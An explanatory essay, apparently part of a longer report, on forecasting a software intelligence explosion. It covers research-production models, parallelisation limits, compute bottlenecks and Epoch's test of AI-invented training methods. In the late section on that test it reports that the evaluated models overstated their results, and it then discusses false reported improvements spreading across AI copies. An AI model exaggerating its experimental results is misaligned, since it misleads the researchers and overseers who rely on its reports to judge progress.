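An AI company can use copies of its best model to work on a better one. If the new model needs less compute for the same work, the company can run more copies on the same chips and do more research. Some forecasters expect this loop to produce an intelligence explosion even if nobody builds another chip. Their forecasts depend heavily on how much an extra copy adds, so the dispute about λ matters here too.

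### A model of research

Most of these forecasts use a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* lists several that do, including Epoch AI's. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much it does with a unit of compute, and let R be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β,

where δ is a constant. As before, λ measures how far researchers get in each other's way. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the same researchers make progress 2^β times more slowly.

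With λ = 0.75, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 178 times as fast (1,000^0.75). This is true only at first, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

On fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies. R then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

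Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. It starts with one researcher and assumes that two papers double the software's efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same hardware can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and the next doubling takes four and a half. If the second doubling takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In that case efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, by which point the model is no longer a useful description.

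### The same history, very different forecasts

When research effort and software both grow at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI has estimated this ratio from historical data in several fields. Forethought reports Epoch's central estimates as 0.8 for chess programs, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought's best guess for AI software as a whole was between 1 and 4, which it lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware.

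These data can't tell us λ itself. Steady growth is equally consistent with researchers who rarely duplicate each other's work but soon run out of easy ideas, and with researchers who often duplicate each other's work but have plenty of easy ideas left. The difference matters a lot once the number of researchers jumps. Suppose λ/β is 1.2, software efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimated in 2025, and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by 1,000:

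| λ | β | Initial speedup | Time until the model gives infinite efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 501 times | 3.5 days |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 178 times | 12 days |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 8 times | 22 months |

All three rows fit the same history, so forecasters can agree on whether an explosion would happen and still disagree about whether anyone would have time to react.

There is little evidence on λ. The value of 0.75 is an assumption. Ord's range of 0.5 to 0.7 comes from small teams of agents, mostly on tasks other than AI research, and Cursor's badly organised team of 20 had a λ of at most 0.4. Measuring λ for AI research would require changing the number of researchers sharply while the remaining ideas stayed equally hard to find.

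Even people who take an intelligence explosion seriously don't seem to believe the upper rows of the table. At 178 times the present speed, software efficiency would double in about a day. Forethought expects AI to supply orders of magnitude more research labour than people do now, but its rough guess is that efficiency would double every month or two, which is three to six times the present speed. If research effort rose a thousandfold, that speedup would imply a λ of only about 0.2.

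### Trammell's limit on useful researchers

The economist Phil Trammell thinks the formula itself is wrong for very large numbers of researchers. In the standard model, enough researchers can achieve any speed of progress. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

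He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at once. The number of researchers or this technology, whichever is scarcer, limits effective research effort. If a laboratory's methods let at most 10,000 copies work usefully, another 990,000 add nothing until the methods improve.

Prove2Me's map of unproved statements, which let Anthropic's copies divide up the work on Fermat's Last Theorem, is a good example. Trammell's example for the factory is a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes at once.

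What happens after automation depends on how fast these methods improve. Trammell distinguishes three cases, which we can illustrate with Forethought's example in which each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last:

| Growth in usable researchers per software doubling | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 2 times, as fast as the number of copies | Explosion after 8 months |
| 1.6 times | Explosion after 32 months |
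| 1.5 times | Each doubling takes 2 months, with no acceleration |

If the number of usable researchers grew by a factor of less than 1.5 with each doubling, progress would slow. A small difference in how quickly laboratories learn to organise copies could therefore determine whether an explosion happens.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't make use of unlimited copies. The first is that some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so, as in Amdahl's law, extra workers can shorten an experiment only up to a point. Forethought replies that better software can make training runs shorter. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger system. But runs would get shorter only as these improvements arrived.

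The second reason is coordination, since a million copies are useful only if they choose different plans and learn from each other's results. Trammell expects AIs that do research to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know. He thinks this could cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

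Trammell doesn't claim that these limits will prevent an explosion. He believes that methods for dividing research among many workers have usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the bigger problem. But the number of researchers was growing slowly then, and nobody has measured how fast these methods could improve if copies of an AI also worked on them.

He proposes giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of agents and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The problem could be speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents start repeating each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

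Measuring progress over a fixed period would make λ look too low, because a larger team gets further and so reaches harder problems sooner. Timing how long each team takes to reach the same target would avoid this. If ten times as many agents reached the target in a fifth of the time, λ would be about 0.7. NanoGPT also takes little compute to train, so the result might not apply to research that needs thousands of chips for each experiment.

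### More copies or more capable ones

Jones's model treats many weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that, under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on the tasks AI can already do, so higher efficiency is like having more copies. This distinction doesn't quite match the one between more copies and smarter ones, because getting better at a task AI already does counts as efficiency, and only taking over a new task counts as capability.

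The main theorem is that, with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability each improve fast enough. Faster improvement in one can't make up for improvement that is too slow in the other.

One of the proof's two limits on research effort is the total labour available, which is the human researchers plus the work the AI copies can do. If AI learns new tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks. Total labour stays fixed while ideas get harder to find, so progress slows.

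The other ceiling comes from the tasks that only people can do. If these make up a share h of the research, and there are L human researchers, then research effort can't exceed

L / h^(1/(1 − σ)),

however many copies the company runs. Here σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At σ = 0 it can't at all, and if people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, research can be at most ten times what the people would do alone. At 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption, the limit is about 370 times. According to AISI's *Technical primer* of November 2026, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so h isn't close to zero yet.

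As software improves, both ceilings rise, and in the long run research effort grows only as fast as the lower one. If efficiency grows as A^η and the human-only share shrinks as A^(−μ), progress accelerates when

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

Both conditions contain λ, so a low enough value would rule out an explosion however quickly AI's capabilities improved.

### An estimate close to the threshold

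Tadepalli turns each condition into a ratio that must be above 1. The efficiency ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast AI takes over longer research tasks, counting only the 46% of the growth that comes from better software.

The capability ratio is 3.45, well above the threshold, and the efficiency ratio is 1.07, barely above it. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure isn't the probability of an explosion.

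The figure of 1.07 is an average of very different estimates, and other reasonable choices from the same paper's data give different answers:

| How to calculate the efficiency ratio | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Tadepalli's main estimate | 1.07 |
| Using only the falling cost of running models | 1.36 |
| Using only improvements that work equally well at any scale | 0.10 |
| Counting chips for experiments as research effort | 0.80 |

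The third row uses Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most of the measured progress came from methods whose advantage grows with compute. This row is probably too pessimistic, because researchers had little reason to look for other improvements while their supply of chips was growing. They would have more reason to look in an explosion on fixed hardware, where they couldn't count on new chips to make their methods more effective.

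The data also come from human researchers. If λ was 0.75 for them and is 0.6 for AI copies, because copies think more alike, the efficiency ratio falls from 1.07 to 0.86 and the acceleration disappears. If copies coordinate better than people do, the ratio rises instead, so the estimate is too close to 1 to show whether progress would accelerate.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. It uses a different measure of capability, Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. It calculates that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive.

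To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. Staff at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

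They calculated their threshold by assuming that λ/β is 1. If it were 2, which is within Forethought's range, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the estimated 9% would exceed it.

They also give a rough estimate of how many extra copies would match a gain in intelligence. Based on older data, one extra point on the index is worth as much as running about 16% to 35% more copies. At that rate, the 16-point difference between the two Claude models is worth as much as running between 11 and 120 times as many copies. Such a wide range is a good reason not to base a forecast on the number of copies alone.

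### Copies need chips for experiments

Tadepalli's main model includes the chips that run the AI researchers but not the chips they need for experiments. One of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is that the researchers would have too few chips for experiments, a problem known as a compute bottleneck.

Economists often describe such bottlenecks with a CES production function ("constant elasticity of substitution"):

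Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the speed of progress, K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour, all equal to 1 today. The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If it is negative, progress has a ceiling however much labour the company adds:

| ρ | 1,000 times the labour | A million times the labour | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 2 times as fast | 2 | 2 |
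| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Epoch AI pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of brilliant copies would speed up progress by less than a factor of six. Progress would then slow as ideas kept getting harder to find.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck. Estimates of ρ usually come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but AI could increase research labour by a factor of thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, businesses find new ways to use whichever input is plentiful, which brings ρ closer to zero, and fast-thinking copies might reorganise their research in this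 way within weeks.

Its most persuasive reply is that progress depends directly on experiments rather than chips. If better software makes training twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given quality. The supply of experiments then grows along with the number of copies, so neither input is fixed and the original argument no longer works.

A sceptic can answer that the important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that the number researchers could run wouldn't grow if hardware were fixed. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software kept improving. This is decent evidence that researchers can learn a lot from smaller experiments. But the supply of chips was still growing throughout that decade,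 and Forethought concedes in an earlier report that each new scale may have made new, easy improvements available. With fixed hardware, researchers would have no new scales to explore.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the bottleneck in 2025, and Tadepalli recounts that their answer depended on which compute they counted. If all research compute counts, researchers and compute replace each other easily, which means limited compute puts no ceiling on progress. If only experiments at the largest scale count, there is almost no room for substitution, so extra researchers would be nearly useless without more chips.

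Forethought also argues that ceilings below about ten times the present speed are implausible, because many copies could design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. This judgement is based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and someone who expects a strong bottleneck would disagree with it. Forethought settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 10 to 32 times as fast, so the bottleneck would matter mainly in the later stages of an explosion. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance of a very large explosion, defined as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

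Recent progress at Anthropic is consistent with a weak bottleneck. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November METR report which found that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and saw no strong diminishing returns. However, it estimated the speedup at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and companies were still adding chips. Doubling the old speed would also leave Anthropic below the ceiling in nearly every row of the table, so we can't use this result to determine which row is right.

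Hardware won't stay fixed. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a study by economists including Tom Davidson, treats this as a second feedback loop alongside research. This loop could relieve the hardware bottleneck, but only as fast as companies can build factories and data centres, which is slower than writing software.

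### Can today's models invent a training method?

All these models depend on the assumption that an AI researcher can produce worthwhile new ideas. Epoch AI published a direct test of this in October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked AI models to invent a training method that would match a recent human invention they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

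The models had thousands of dollars' worth of chip time for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even with prior knowledge of it.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw a similar weakness in its experiments. Its agents improved on their starting point, but none found a fundamentally new method, and the best results combined ideas close to those in published research. The models also differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how carefully they interpreted noisy results.

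Epoch's test is good evidence that these models couldn't yet replace a successful research team from start to finish, but weaker evidence about how they compare with a typical researcher. Epoch chose a human method that had worked well enough to publish, and most people who spend a few thousand dollars on experiments don't invent a publishable method either. Epoch also used only one human method, and the two scores are far enough apart that another method might have given a different ranking.

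The test doesn't measure λ, because it compares models, not teams of different sizes. It also doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI that doesn't invent new methods. If copies write code, run experiments and fix faults while people supply the ideas, research can still speed up, as it apparently has at Anthropic. Inventing methods would then be, in Tadepalli's terms, one of the tasks that only people can do, and it would limit how much the extra copies achieve.

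The exaggerated reports could be a bigger problem for a large team than for a single agent. The copies that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem could rely on Lean to catch each other's mistakes, but a training experiment has no such checker. If one in ten reported improvements is false and a copy combines five of them without repeating the experiments, the chance that all five are real is 59%. Finding any false ones takes more time on the same scarce chips.
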